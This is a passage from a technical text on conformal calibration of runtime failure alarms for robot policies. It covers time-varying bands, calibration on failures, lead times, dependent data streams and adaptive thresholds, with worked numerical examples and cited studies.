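A time-varying band fixes this by comparing each score with what is usual at that point in an episode. Diquigiovanni and colleagues introduced the construction for curves in general in *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021). Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, adapted it to robot policies. It has four steps:

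1. Divide the calibration episodes into two groups, A and B.
2. From group A, compute the mean score $\mu(t)$ at each step and a width $w(t)$, which is larger where normal scores vary more.
3. For each episode $j$ in group B, compute its largest deviation in units of the width,
$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_{j,t} - \mu(t)}{w(t)}.$$
4. Let $h$ be the $k$-th largest of these deviations, with $k = \lfloor \alpha(n_B+1) \rfloor$, where $n_B$ is the size of group B. The threshold at step $t$ is $\mu(t) + h\,w(t)$.

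A new episode crosses this threshold at some step exactly when its own largest deviation exceeds $h$. Once group A has fixed the two curves, the deviations of the group B episodes and the new one are exchangeable, so the probability is again at most $\alpha$. The band is therefore the maximum-score method applied to a rescaled score, and a constant threshold is the special case $\mu(t) = 0$ and $w(t) = 1$. (Xu and colleagues print the difference in step 3 the other way round, presumably by mistake, since that would measure drops below the mean.)

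Suppose the corridor has a mean of 0.6 and a width of 0.4, the doorway has a mean of 2.0 and a width of 0.8, and calibration gives $h = 1.75$. The threshold is then 3.4 at the doorway but 1.3 in the corridor, so the corridor error of 2.5 sets off the alarm.

The guarantee holds for any positive width curve chosen without using group B. Xu and colleagues use either a constant or the largest deviation from the mean in group A, after excluding the most extreme episodes. *The Importance of Being a Band* proves that, for large samples, a data-driven width curve of this kind gives bands at least as efficient as constant-width ones.

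In tests by Römer and colleagues, replacing a constant threshold with a band raised the share of failures detected from 59 to 72 per cent and lowered the share of successful episodes with no alarm from 87 to 84 per cent. A third threshold, set separately at each step with no guarantee for the whole episode, detected 91 per cent of failures, but only 65 per cent of successful episodes had no alarm. Xu and colleagues applied the band to an existing score in eight simulated settings. Alarms came earlier in all eight, but a weighted measure of accuracy improved in only five.

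The band needs more data, because group A's episodes are no longer used to calibrate $h$. The guarantee is also easy to lose when group B is small. Römer and colleagues state their theorem for the band with the ordinary 95 per cent quantile of the deviations. For 20 episodes this is the second-largest deviation, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5 per cent. The rank formula requires the largest deviation, which gives 4.8 per cent. In their hardware experiments, Xu and colleagues set a nominal rate of 5 per cent with as few as 12 episodes in group B. Even the largest of 12 deviations only guarantees a rate of at most 1/13, or 7.7 per cent.

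### Episodes of different lengths

Episodes usually differ in length, and the maximum-score method needs no adjustment for this. A long delivery has more chances of a high score, but so did the long deliveries in the calibration set.

A band needs values of $\mu(t)$ and $w(t)$ at late steps that few episodes in group A have reached. Engineers can hold the last well-estimated values constant or treat an overrun as an infinite deviation, so that taking too long sets off the alarm. The proof still holds under either rule if the rule is fixed in advance and applies equally to calibration and new episodes. Engineers can also extend a short episode by repeating its last score. This can only make the bound more cautious, since no real alarm can sound after the episode has ended.

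Another solution is to make all episodes equally long. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) uses data from one robot that keeps moving until step 50 even if it has already finished its task. But in the paper's simulated tasks, an episode stops at success, while a failure runs until the time limit. A score summed over the whole episode may therefore detect failures merely because they last longer. Römer and colleagues found that this explained most of the success of such scores. To avoid this, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compare detectors using only the steps up to the length of the shortest episode for each task.

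Bands also depend on elapsed time rather than the robot's position. If the robot is delayed by ten seconds, it reaches the doorway after the threshold has dropped back to its corridor level. The bound still holds because calibration episodes include such delays too, but the delays increase $h$, which loosens the threshold everywhere. Measuring progress as a fraction of the episode's total length would align the doorways better, but that length is unknown while the robot is still moving.

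### What calibration on successes leaves open

Römer, Xu and Francis-Meretzki and their colleagues all calibrate on successful episodes. So does *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which applies the band to policies that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. What they obtain is

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{success}) \le \alpha,$$

a bound on false alarms among successes only. If 80 of 100 deliveries succeed, a 5 per cent alarm will on average flag at most four of these. It may flag all twenty failures or none of them. If it flags none, then more than a fifth of the deliveries that pass without an alarm will have failed.

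### Calibrating on failures

The rank argument works for any exchangeable cases, so an engineer who has collected failed episodes can use it to bound the miss rate instead. Let $F_1, \dots, F_m$ be the largest scores of $m$ failed episodes, each taken over the steps up to the failure, and let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable miss rate. Set the threshold $c$ to the $k$-th *smallest* of them, with $k = \lfloor \varepsilon(m+1) \rfloor$, and sound the alarm when a score reaches $c$. The alarm misses a new failure only if its largest score is below $c$, so that it ranks among the $k$ lowest of $m+1$. Hence

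$$P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{failure}) \le \frac{k}{m+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

With nineteen failed deliveries and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the threshold is the lowest of the nineteen peaks.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used this idea to warn drivers of dangerous situations. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) applied it to whole episodes. A person watched runs of a drone's policy and stopped each one when it became unsafe. The alarm goes off when the drone comes within distance $r$ of any recorded stopping state. Feldman and colleagues calibrate $r$ on the last state of each failed run. This is enough because a run with no alarm has no alarm at its last state. Calibrating on the largest score over the whole run allows a stricter threshold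 with the same bound, but it may count an early alarm unrelated to the failure as a successful warning.

Failures are scarce, so Feldman and colleagues use all $N$ of them both to define the score and to calibrate it, rather than splitting them into two groups. They compute the distance from each stopping state to its nearest neighbour among the others, and take the $\lceil (1-\varepsilon)(N+1) \rceil$-th smallest of these distances as $r$. Full conformal prediction would add the new state to the collection before computing the distances. Adding a point cannot lengthen any existing nearest-neighbour distance, so the $r$ computed without it is at least as large as the exact threshold and catches at least as many failures. With 25 failures, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent.

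A bound on the miss rate also limits how often the robot fails without warning. If $\beta$ is the probability that an episode fails, then

$$P(\text{failure without warning}) = P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{failure})\,\beta \le \varepsilon\beta.$$

If a robot fails on 20 per cent of deliveries and its alarm misses at most 5 per cent of those failures, at most 1 per cent of all deliveries fail without an alarm. To keep such missed failures below a share $\eta$ of all deliveries, the engineer sets $\varepsilon = \eta/\beta$. Feldman and colleagues suggest estimating $\beta$ from the share of demonstration runs that failed, or using a more cautious upper bound, since too low an estimate makes $\varepsilon$ too large.

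### Building in a lead time

A warning at the moment of collision is useless. To guarantee at least $L$ steps of notice, the calibration ignores the last $L$ steps before each failure. If episode $i$ fails at step $T_i$, it contributes

$$F_i^{(L)} = \max_{t \le T_i - L} s_{i,t}.$$

The threshold follows as before, and the proof now bounds the probability that a failing episode has no alarm by step $T_i - L$. Feldman and colleagues describe the equivalent for single states, where the state several steps before the failure is marked as the unsafe one. An episode that fails within its first $L$ steps has no usable score and counts as a miss. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of failures happen that early, no threshold can meet the requirement.

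Leaving out the last steps usually removes the highest scores, which lowers the threshold. The effect on false alarms can be severe, as in this invented example with nineteen failed deliveries and the seven normal deliveries from the first section, whose peaks were 2.1, 1.7, 3.0, 1.9, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2:

| Notice required | Threshold (lowest of the nineteen peaks) | Normal deliveries flagged |
|---|---|---|
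| none | 2.6 | 1 of 7 |
| 10 seconds | 2.0 | 4 of 7 |
| 20 seconds | 1.4 | 7 of 7 |

This also requires knowing when each failure happened. The time of a collision is easy to identify, but when a parcel is on its way to the wrong office, the moment of failure depends on who labels the recording. Feldman and colleagues accept this and let the alarm reflect how cautious the labeler was.

### The price in failures and false alarms

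By the same count as for false alarms, a miss rate of $\varepsilon$ requires at least $1/\varepsilon - 1$ failures. With fewer, the alarm must sometimes go off regardless of the score. Luo and colleagues prove how often, for any rule that uses only the ranking of the new score among the $m$ failures. Suppose the rule follows the ranking with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise always warns. A new failure is equally likely to take any of $m+1$ ranks. If the rule stays silent for even one of these, it misses at least $\gamma/(m+1)$ of failures, so $\gamma$ can be at most $(m+1)\varepsilon$. The unconditional warnings affect safe episodes too, and therefore

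$$\text{false-alarm rate} \ge 1 - (m+1)\,\varepsilon.$$

With nine failures and a target miss rate of 5 per cent, at least half of all safe episodes will set off the alarm. With nineteen failures, this minimum no longer applies, and the false alarm rate depends on how well the score separates failures from successes. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 failures for this target.

They contrast this with standard learning theory, in which the number of failures needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. The formula they use for it gives about 460 failures for 90 per cent confidence in a 5 per cent miss rate. This comparison overstates the conformal method's advantage, because the single-threshold calculation in the previous section shows that 45 independent failures are enough for 90 per cent confidence that the threshold actually drawn misses at most 5 per cent. The true gap is between 19 failures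 for an average guarantee and 45 for this stronger one.

For a fixed target rate $\eta$ of unannounced failures, a more reliable robot needs a shorter trial. A robot that fails on a fraction $\beta$ of deliveries needs $\beta/\eta - 1$ failures, which take about $1/\eta - 1/\beta$ deliveries to collect. With $\eta$ at 1 per cent, a robot that fails on 20 per cent of deliveries needs 19 failures, or about 95 deliveries, and one that fails on 5 per cent needs four failures, or about 80 deliveries. With only four failures, however, the second robot's alarm may miss one failure in five.

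An alarm can also meet both bounds if the threshold calibrated on failures is no lower than the one calibrated on successes. Whether this condition holds depends on the score. A later section covers certifying both rates together.

### When the alarm interrupts the robot

The proofs so far assume that the alarm does not affect the episode, but its purpose is to trigger an intervention by a person or a system. Suppose the same delivery runs twice, with the same wheel slips and the same people stepping out of the lift, but the alarm applies the brakes in only one run. The two runs are identical up to the first alarm, so that alarm sounds at the same step in both or in neither. Its probability is therefore the same as in a run without intervention, and the bounds still hold.

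A false alarm now means an alarm on a delivery that would have succeeded if the robot had been left alone. Once the robot has stopped, nobody can check whether the delivery would have succeeded, so operators can measure the false-alarm rate in service only if they sometimes let the robot continue after an alarm.

Logs can also give a misleading miss rate. Suppose the robot that fails 20 per cent of the time makes 1,000 deliveries, with an alarm that misses 5 per cent of failures. Without braking, 200 deliveries would fail. The alarm catches 190 of these, and if braking prevents them all, the log contains only the ten failures that had no warning. The miss rate computed from the log is then 100 per cent, although the alarm missed only 5 per cent of the failures that would have happened without braking. The bound $\varepsilon\beta$ on the probability of a failure without an alarm is safer to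 quote, because a delivery without an alarm turns out the same with or without the monitor. Here $\beta$ is still the failure rate without the monitor.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, apply the first-alarm argument to an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Its controller always keeps a safe fallback manoeuvre ready, and the alarm must trigger the fallback by the time the camera's position estimate becomes unreliable. They calibrate on the anomaly score at the first unreliable step of each run. An alarm at that step is enough, so they don't need to analyse the dependence between successive checks. If the controller or the environment differs between calibration and service, their bound on the miss rate grows by the total variation distance between the calibration and service distributions at that step. This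 extra term disappears if the environment stays the same and the calibration runs use the same controller as in service. During the calibration runs, a supervisor with access to the true position triggers the fallback at the first fault.

The guarantee does not cover alarms after the first. If an operator pushes the robot away from a wall and lets it drive on, the rest of the delivery starts from a place and time that no calibration episode contained. To cover a second alarm, engineers would need calibration episodes that include the same intervention. It is simpler to count the delivery as finished and start a new one from the mail room.

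A monitor that influences the robot before any alarm loses the guarantee, because the two runs then differ from the start. Feldman and colleagues show this with a policy that treats the flagged region as an obstacle and steers round it. Any failure that still happens must then lie outside the region, where the monitor raises no alarm. In their simulated test, this policy collided in 32 per cent of runs, compared with 14 per cent when a planned path that entered the region triggered a backup controller instead.

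### Conditions for the guarantee

All of these bounds require a fixed policy. The policy may choose actions at random, but its probability of choosing each action in a given situation must be the same in deployment as during calibration. Even a software update can break this condition.

Tasks and start states must also come from the same distribution in calibration and testing. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* notes that its guarantee assumes exchangeable calibration and test episodes, an assumption that fails for tasks absent from the calibration set. Even when the mix of tasks stays the same, the bound holds only on average across tasks. If one delivery in ten goes to the fourth floor, a 5 per cent bound allows false alarms on half of those deliveries if the others cause none. Any failures used for calibration must be ones the policy produces by itself, in their natural proportions, which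 crashes staged by an engineer are unlikely to match.

Finally, the score must stay frozen and must not have been fitted to the calibration episodes. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires separate episodes for training the score and for calibration, but they used the same ones for both because this worked well in their experiments and spared them a second round of data collection. Choosing the window length or the width curve by looking at the calibration scores violates the same requirement.

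## Proofs for one long stream of dependent steps

Suppose the robot now collects and delivers parcels continuously, instead of starting each delivery afresh from the mail room, and produces one anomaly score per second. This gives a single stream of scores instead of separate episodes, with $S_1, \dots, S_n$ from a period of normal running and $S_{n+1}$ as the next score. An engineer can still set the threshold at the $K$-th largest of the $n$ scores, with $K = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$. But neighbouring scores depend on each other, so the rank argument fails and the false-alarm rate may exceed $\alpha$. The size of the possible excess depends on how quickly the dependence fades over time.

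### Fading dependence

A high score at noon makes a high score one second later likely, because the robot is still in the same doorway, but it is almost no help in predicting the score at three o'clock. Statisticians call a process *mixing* if its past and future become nearly independent once a long enough gap separates them. A common measure of the remaining dependence across a gap of $a$ steps is the coefficient $\beta(a)$. It is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of past and future and the one they would have if independent. The process is *β-mixing* if $\beta(a)$ shrinks to zero as the gap grows.

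*Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) proves that unmodified split calibration loses only a little coverage on such data. The proof assumes that the process is also *stationary*, meaning that stretches of the same length have the same distribution whenever they start. It cuts the stream into blocks longer than the dependence lasts and compares them with independent blocks. If dependence lasts about $t$ steps, $n$ scores carry about as much information as $n/t$ independent ones. A threshold estimated from $N$ independent scores has a false-alarm rate that is off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the loss of coverage is of order $\sqrt{t/n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

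For a robot with a fixed policy, the natural model is a *Markov chain*, in which the future depends on the past only through the present. The state-action pairs form such a chain, because the next pair $(s', a')$ has probability $T(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a' \mid s')$ whatever happened earlier. The *mixing time* $t_{\text{mix}}$ of a chain is the number of steps after which its distribution is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of its long-run distribution, from any starting point. Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, bound the coverage loss by a term of order

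$$\sqrt{\frac{t_{\text{mix}} \ln n}{n}}.$$

The chain must be *geometrically ergodic*, which means its distribution approaches the long-run distribution exponentially fast. It need not start in that distribution, so the engineer can begin recording soon after switching the robot on. The bound is useful only if $n$ is much larger than the mixing time, which can require a long recording. If battery charge affects the scores and a charge lasts eight hours, a week of recording produces 604,800 scores but only 21 battery cycles.

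Zheng and Proutiere also tried thinning the calibration data, keeping only every $K$-th score so that the rest depend less on each other. With the best spacing, which grows like $t_{\text{mix}} \ln n$, the loss falls to order $t_{\text{mix}}/(n \ln n)$. But thinning can leave too few scores. With a mixing time of 10, a spacing of $10 \ln 1000 \approx 69$ reduces 1,000 scores to 14, and a 5 per cent alarm needs at least 19. In tests on exchange rates and electricity prices, thinned and ordinary calibration both came close to the nominal coverage.

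### The switch coefficient

The square-root bounds are too loose for the average false-alarm rate. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, started from a simulation in which each error is the sum of the latest $t+1$ terms in a sequence of independent Gaussian numbers, so errors more than $t$ steps apart are independent. They set the nominal coverage to 90 per cent and averaged a million trials for each combination of $t$ and $n$. Coverage was exact for $t = 0$ and otherwise fell short by an amount that seemed proportional to $t/n$.

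To explain this, they ask how easily one could tell that somebody had rearranged the stream. Take ten scores and delete five of them in one of two ways:

- Delete the third to seventh scores, which leaves $(S_1, S_2, S_8, S_9, S_{10})$.
- Delete the fourth to eighth scores and swap the two remaining parts, which leaves $(S_9, S_{10}, S_1, S_2, S_3)$.

Both lists have a break after the second entry. If dependence fades within five steps, the two parts of each list are nearly independent, so the lists have nearly the same distribution even though one ends with the newest score, $S_{10}$, and the other ends with an old score, $S_3$.

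In general, choose a position $k$ and a number $\tau$ of scores to delete. For $k \le n - \tau$, the two lists are

$$\Delta^0_{k,\tau} = (S_1, \dots, S_{n+1-\tau-k},\; S_{n+2-k}, \dots, S_{n+1}),$$

$$\Delta^1_{k,\tau} = (S_{k+\tau+1}, \dots, S_{n+1},\; S_1, \dots, S_k).$$

For larger $k$, both are unbroken runs of $n+1-\tau$ scores, one ending in $S_{n+1}$ and the other in $S_k$. The *switch coefficient* is the total variation distance between them,

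$$\Psi_{k,\tau} = d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\Delta^0_{k,\tau}, \Delta^1_{k,\tau}),$$

and $\bar\Psi_\tau$ is its average over $k = 1, \dots, n+1$. For exchangeable scores it is zero. For a stationary process it is at most $2\beta(\tau)$, since each list is within $\beta(\tau)$ of a list made of two independent parts. If the score was trained on separate data and looks at one observation at a time, Barber and Pananjady's theorem gives

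$$P(\text{alarm at step } n+1) \le \alpha + \min_\tau \Big\{ \frac{\tau}{n+1} + \bar\Psi_\tau \Big\}.$$

We can derive this from the rank argument in three steps:

1. The alarm goes off only if $S_{n+1}$ is among the $K$ highest of all $n+1$ scores. Deleting other scores cannot worsen its rank, so it is also among the $K$ highest in $\Delta^0_{k,\tau}$, where it comes last.
2. The last entry of $\Delta^1_{k,\tau}$ is $S_k$. The probability that the last entry is among the $K$ highest differs between the two lists by at most $\Psi_{k,\tau}$.
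3. If $S_k$ is among the $K$ highest in $\Delta^1_{k,\tau}$, it is among the $K+\tau$ highest of the full stream, because only $\tau$ scores are missing. At most $K+\tau$ positions can satisfy this. Averaging over all $k$ therefore gives a probability of at most $(K+\tau)/(n+1) + \bar\Psi_\tau$.

In the simulation, deleting $\tau = t$ scores makes the two parts independent, so the switch coefficient is zero and the loss is at most $t/(n+1)$. For $t = 10$ and $n = 1000$ this is about one percentage point, compared with 10 points for $\sqrt{t/n}$. A 5 per cent alarm would have a false-alarm rate of at most 6 per cent instead of 15. The table shows how the rates compare for larger calibration sets, leaving out constant factors and treating $t = 10$ as the mixing time:

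| Calibration scores | $\sqrt{t \ln n / n}$ | $\sqrt{t/n}$ | $t/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 points | 10 points | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 9.6 points | 3.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 100,000 | 3.4 points | 1 point | 0.01 points |

The square root comes from bounding how far the threshold deviates in a single run. Across many runs, thresholds that are too high largely offset those that are too low, and the guarantee concerns only the average. Barber and Pananjady also show that their bound cannot be improved much for β-mixing processes in general, because for some stationary processes the loss is at least about a quarter of what the bound allows.

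Most anomaly scores for robots use more than one observation. If a score also uses the previous $L$ observations, the loss is at most $(\tau + L)/(n - L + 1) + 2\beta(\tau)$ for stationary data. In the example, using 20 earlier observations raises this bound from 1 point to 3. Training the score on an earlier part of the same stream makes the earliest calibration scores depend on the training data, but allowing for this raises the bound only from 1.0 to about 1.1 points.

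The loss matters more when alarms must be rare, because the bound adds it to $\alpha$. At one score per second, an operator who accepts one false alarm a day needs $\alpha = 1/86{,}400$, which requires at least a full day of calibration data. With exactly one day of data and $t = 10$, the possible loss is ten times $\alpha$, so the guarantee allows eleven false alarms a day. With ten days of data, it allows two.

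### False alarms in clusters

Even if the average rate is right, false alarms in a dependent stream arrive in clusters. Suppose each false alarm belongs to a burst lasting 20 seconds, for example while the robot crosses a wet patch, and the bursts start independently. A rate of 5 per cent then means an average of 2.5 bursts per 1,000 seconds. About one 1,000-second period in twelve will have no false alarms, and about one in nine will have at least five bursts, a realised rate of 10 per cent or more. An engineer who sees only one such period could easily conclude that the calibration has failed.

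Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, worked out how much the realised rate should vary. Let $I_t$ be 1 if the score at step $t$ exceeds the ideal threshold and 0 otherwise. For a threshold calibrated on $n$ steps and used on the next $m$, the standard error of the realised rate is approximately

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_{h=-\infty}^{\infty} \operatorname{Cov}(I_0, I_h).$$

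For independent scores, only the term $h = 0$ remains and $\sigma^2 = \alpha(1-\alpha)$. Clustering makes the other covariances positive, which increases the standard error. In simulations of two standard models of financial returns, in which calm and turbulent periods alternate, the spread was 1.40 times what exchangeability would imply for one model and 1.97 times for the other. At 1.97 times, about four dependent scores carry as much information as one independent score.

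Suppose an alarm with a nominal rate of 10 per cent is calibrated on 1,000 steps and goes off on 14 per cent of 1,000 test steps. If the scores are independent, the standard error is 1.3 points, so the result is three standard errors above the nominal rate and looks like a fault. If dependence makes the standard error 1.97 times as large, the result is only one and a half standard errors above the nominal rate. In the two simulated models, a 5 per cent test that assumed exchangeability rejected correct calibration in 16 and 32 per cent of runs.

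The problem is worse under *long memory*, where correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. In one such simulation, with more than a million calibration steps and as many test steps, the middle 95 per cent of runs had realised coverage between 84 and 94 per cent, at a nominal 90. The usual bell-curve approximation fails here. Zhai and colleagues instead measure how much realised coverage varies across short windows of the calibration data, calibrating on one part of each window and testing on the next. In hourly forecasts of electricity demand in New England, coverage was 91.2 per cent at a nominal 90. A test based on exchangeability rejected the calibration, but their test did not.

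Zhai and colleagues also show that mixing is not strictly necessary. For example, a series can start at a number between 0 and 1 and, at each step, add the result of a coin toss (0 or 1) and halve the sum. The current number then encodes all earlier tosses, so the series never becomes independent of its past in the way mixing requires. But changing one old toss barely affects the current number, and they prove that this fading influence is enough for the average coverage to approach the nominal level. For scores based on this series, coverage at a nominal 90 per cent was 88.8 per cent with 32 calibration steps and 90.2 per cent with 4,096.

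All these results need a stable regime. Zheng and Proutiere allow the robot to start outside its long-run behaviour, but the chain must keep the same transition probabilities and eventually settle into that behaviour. The results therefore cover a fixed policy in an unchanged environment, because if either changes, the old scores come from a different chain.

### Adjusting the threshold online

Another approach makes no assumption about the data and corrects the threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for forecasting. At each step, their method predicts a set of plausible outcomes and then checks whether the true outcome fell inside. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if it fell outside and 0 otherwise. Instead of always using the nominal error rate $\alpha$, the method uses an adjustable level $\alpha_t$, which it updates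 by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma > 0$ is a step size. The next prediction set contains all outcomes whose score is at most the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of recent scores. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, an error lowers the level by 0.0095, which enlarges the next set. A correct prediction raises it by 0.0005, so nineteen correct predictions offset one error.

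The long-run guarantee follows from two observations. First, $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. When it is below 0, the method uses an infinite threshold, so no error can occur and the level rises. When it is above 1, every prediction counts as an error and the level falls. Since no single update is larger than $\gamma$, the level cannot overshoot by more than that. Second, adding up the updates from step 1 to step $T$ gives

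$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Dividing by $\gamma T$ and using the limits on $\alpha_{T+1}$ yields

$$\Big| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha \Big| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.01$, $T = 10{,}000$ and a starting level of 0.05, the right-hand side is $0.96/100 = 0.0096$. The error frequency over the 10,000 steps therefore lies between about 4 and 6 per cent. The derivation does not use probability, so the bound holds for every possible sequence of data, including one that the robot's own reactions help produce, but it gives no guarantee for any particular step.

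Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the coverage of prediction sets with a fixed level dropped sharply during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of the adjusted sets stayed near 90 per cent.

### How the adjusted alarm falls silent

The Fannie Mae result is a success for forecasting but would be a failure for anomaly detection, because a detector should have flagged the crisis.

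The obvious way to turn the method into an alarm is to count each alarm as an error, so that $\mathrm{err}_t = 1$ when the score exceeds the threshold. By the bound, the overall alarm rate then approaches $\alpha$ for *every* sequence of scores, including one in which every step is anomalous. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the alarm would miss about 95 per cent of the anomalies in that sequence in the long run.

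Suppose a wheel breaks and every later score exceeds all the recorded normal scores, which remain the reference. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the alarm goes off six times in a row, which lowers the level from 0.05 to −0.007. The threshold is then infinite, so the alarm stays silent. After fourteen silent steps the level is back at 0 and the alarm goes off again. From then on it goes off once every twenty steps. Over 10,000 steps with a broken wheel, it goes off 505 times, or 5.05 per cent of the time.

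If a share $\varphi$ of all steps is anomalous, the alarm can flag at most a share $\alpha/\varphi$ of the anomalous steps in the long run. With 20 per cent of steps anomalous and an alarm rate of 5 per cent, it can flag at most one in four anomalous steps, even if the score separates normal from anomalous steps perfectly. In a stream with no anomalies, the same alarm must still go off on 5 per cent of steps in the long run.

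The guarantee is so general because the updates depend only on the record of hits and misses, not on what the scores mean. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) uses this fact to apply the guarantee to a different way of building prediction sets.

A sudden fault still causes a burst of alarms at the beginning. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes a method that adapts its threshold to keep network security alerts to an average of at most one per minute. It gave nearly 50 alerts when an attack began, but it flagged a smaller share of the malicious events than a fixed threshold did, and a smaller share of its alerts were correct. If a robot stops at the first alarm, later missed alarms may not matter. A gradual fault is more dangerous because the threshold can rise along with the scores,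 so there may never be a burst.

### Attempts to keep the alarm useful

One remedy is to update the level only on steps that somebody has confirmed as normal. The derivation then bounds the long-run false-alarm rate only among those steps, and anomalous steps no longer affect the threshold. However, somebody has to label the steps, and the choice of which steps to label must not depend on the alarm. If the system treats every step without an alarm as normal and skips the rest, it never records an error. The level then rises by 0.0005 at each silent step and reaches 1 after 1,900 of them, at which point the alarm is about to sound permanently. If the operator checks only the alarms, every confirmed normal step counts as an error, and six false alarms are enough to silence the detector permanently.

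A smaller step size keeps the alarm sounding longer during a lasting fault, but it also delays the guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.0005$, a broken wheel sets off 106 alarms in a row instead of six, but it takes about 190,000 steps, instead of fewer than 10,000, for the bound to guarantee an alarm rate within one point of the nominal rate. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes the need to choose a step size and also bounds errors over short intervals. This is an improvement for forecasts, but an alarm that adapts faster also stops sounding sooner during a lasting fault.

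*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the alarm level fixed and adapts the weights of past scores. The weights favour past steps whose errors had a similar distribution, such as those at the same phase of a daily cycle. For weights fixed in advance, the false alarm probability exceeds $\alpha$ by at most a weighted average of total variation distances. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the sequence changes when the new score and an old one are swapped. Martinez Gil and colleagues state that the past scores should ideally contain no anomalies, and that the p-values need a correction if a known share of those scores are anomalous. They choose the weights to make the p-values as uniform as possible over time. This is right for a normal stream, but during a long fault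 it would tend to make the faulty steps look normal too.

*Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) looks for points where the series' behaviour changes and then learns a new normal reference. This separates lasting changes from isolated anomalies, but a fault such as a broken wheel is also a lasting change, so someone still has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable. The next section describes methods that leave the threshold unchanged and accumulate evidence that the stream has changed.

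### Adjusted thresholds as an input to the policy

The threshold itself also carries information. During a fault the alarm rate returns to 5 per cent, but the threshold has to rise to bring this about, and a robot can respond to the rise. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, built policies on this idea. Their method adjusts the threshold $q_t$ directly, by a rule equivalent to

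$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha).$$

For scores between 0 and $B$, the error rate over any window of $W$ steps is at most $\alpha + (B+\eta)/(\eta W)$. With $\eta = B/10$, the excess over $\alpha$ is at most $11/W$, which is 1 percentage point for 1,100 steps and 27.5 percentage points for 40 steps.

In their main experiment, a simulated car drove on a four-lane highway with 50 others. A network predicted how close the nearest car would be three steps later, and $q_t$ tracked the error of this prediction at 90 per cent coverage. Huang and colleagues compared two uses of it. A *switching policy* changed from a fast driving policy to a cautious one whenever the prediction plus $q_t$ exceeded a fixed limit. The alternative was to give both numbers to a policy as extra inputs and train it by reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards by trial and error. They trained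 all policies at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second and then allowed higher speeds. The table shows the average time in seconds before a collision, with runs ending after 40 seconds:

| Policy | 20–30 m/s | 20–40 m/s | 20–50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 | 19.4 | 13.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, prediction only | 32.7 | 19.4 | 20.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, prediction and $q_t$ | 32.2 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
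| Switching policy | 38.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 |

The trained policy gained from $q_t$ only in the middle range. Three other versions, which were penalised for entering states where $q_t$ was large, did worse in that range, lasting between 13.1 and 18.0 seconds. Huang and colleagues suspect that $q_t$ was always small during training, so the network never learned what to do when it was large. The hand-written switching rule did not depend on such training. Part of its advantage came from driving more slowly, averaging 24 metres per second in the middle range, compared with 32 for the trained policy that received $q_t$. But at the same collision frequency, it also drove faster than switching rules based on other estimates of uncertainty.

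The guarantee covers the network's predictions and does not directly cover collisions. The system must also find out soon after each prediction whether it was right. To show that the policy as a whole keeps its error rate low, Huang and colleagues further assume that the policy is *eventually safe*, meaning that if $q_t$ stays high for long enough, the policy's actions must lead to situations where the network predicts well. Slowing down may achieve this on a highway.

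Later work applied adaptive conformal inference to robots moving through crowds. *SoNIC* (2024) and *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) combine it with constrained reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximises its reward while keeping a separate cost within a limit. Both run adaptive conformal inference with several step sizes at once, and the 2025 work estimates the uncertainty in pedestrians' predicted paths so that the robot can account for it. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces the circles around predicted positions with ellipses, which can capture correlations between errors in different directions. Its training constraint limits the average cost of the worst episodes rather than of all episodes.

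## Sequential tests that detect when exchangeability fails

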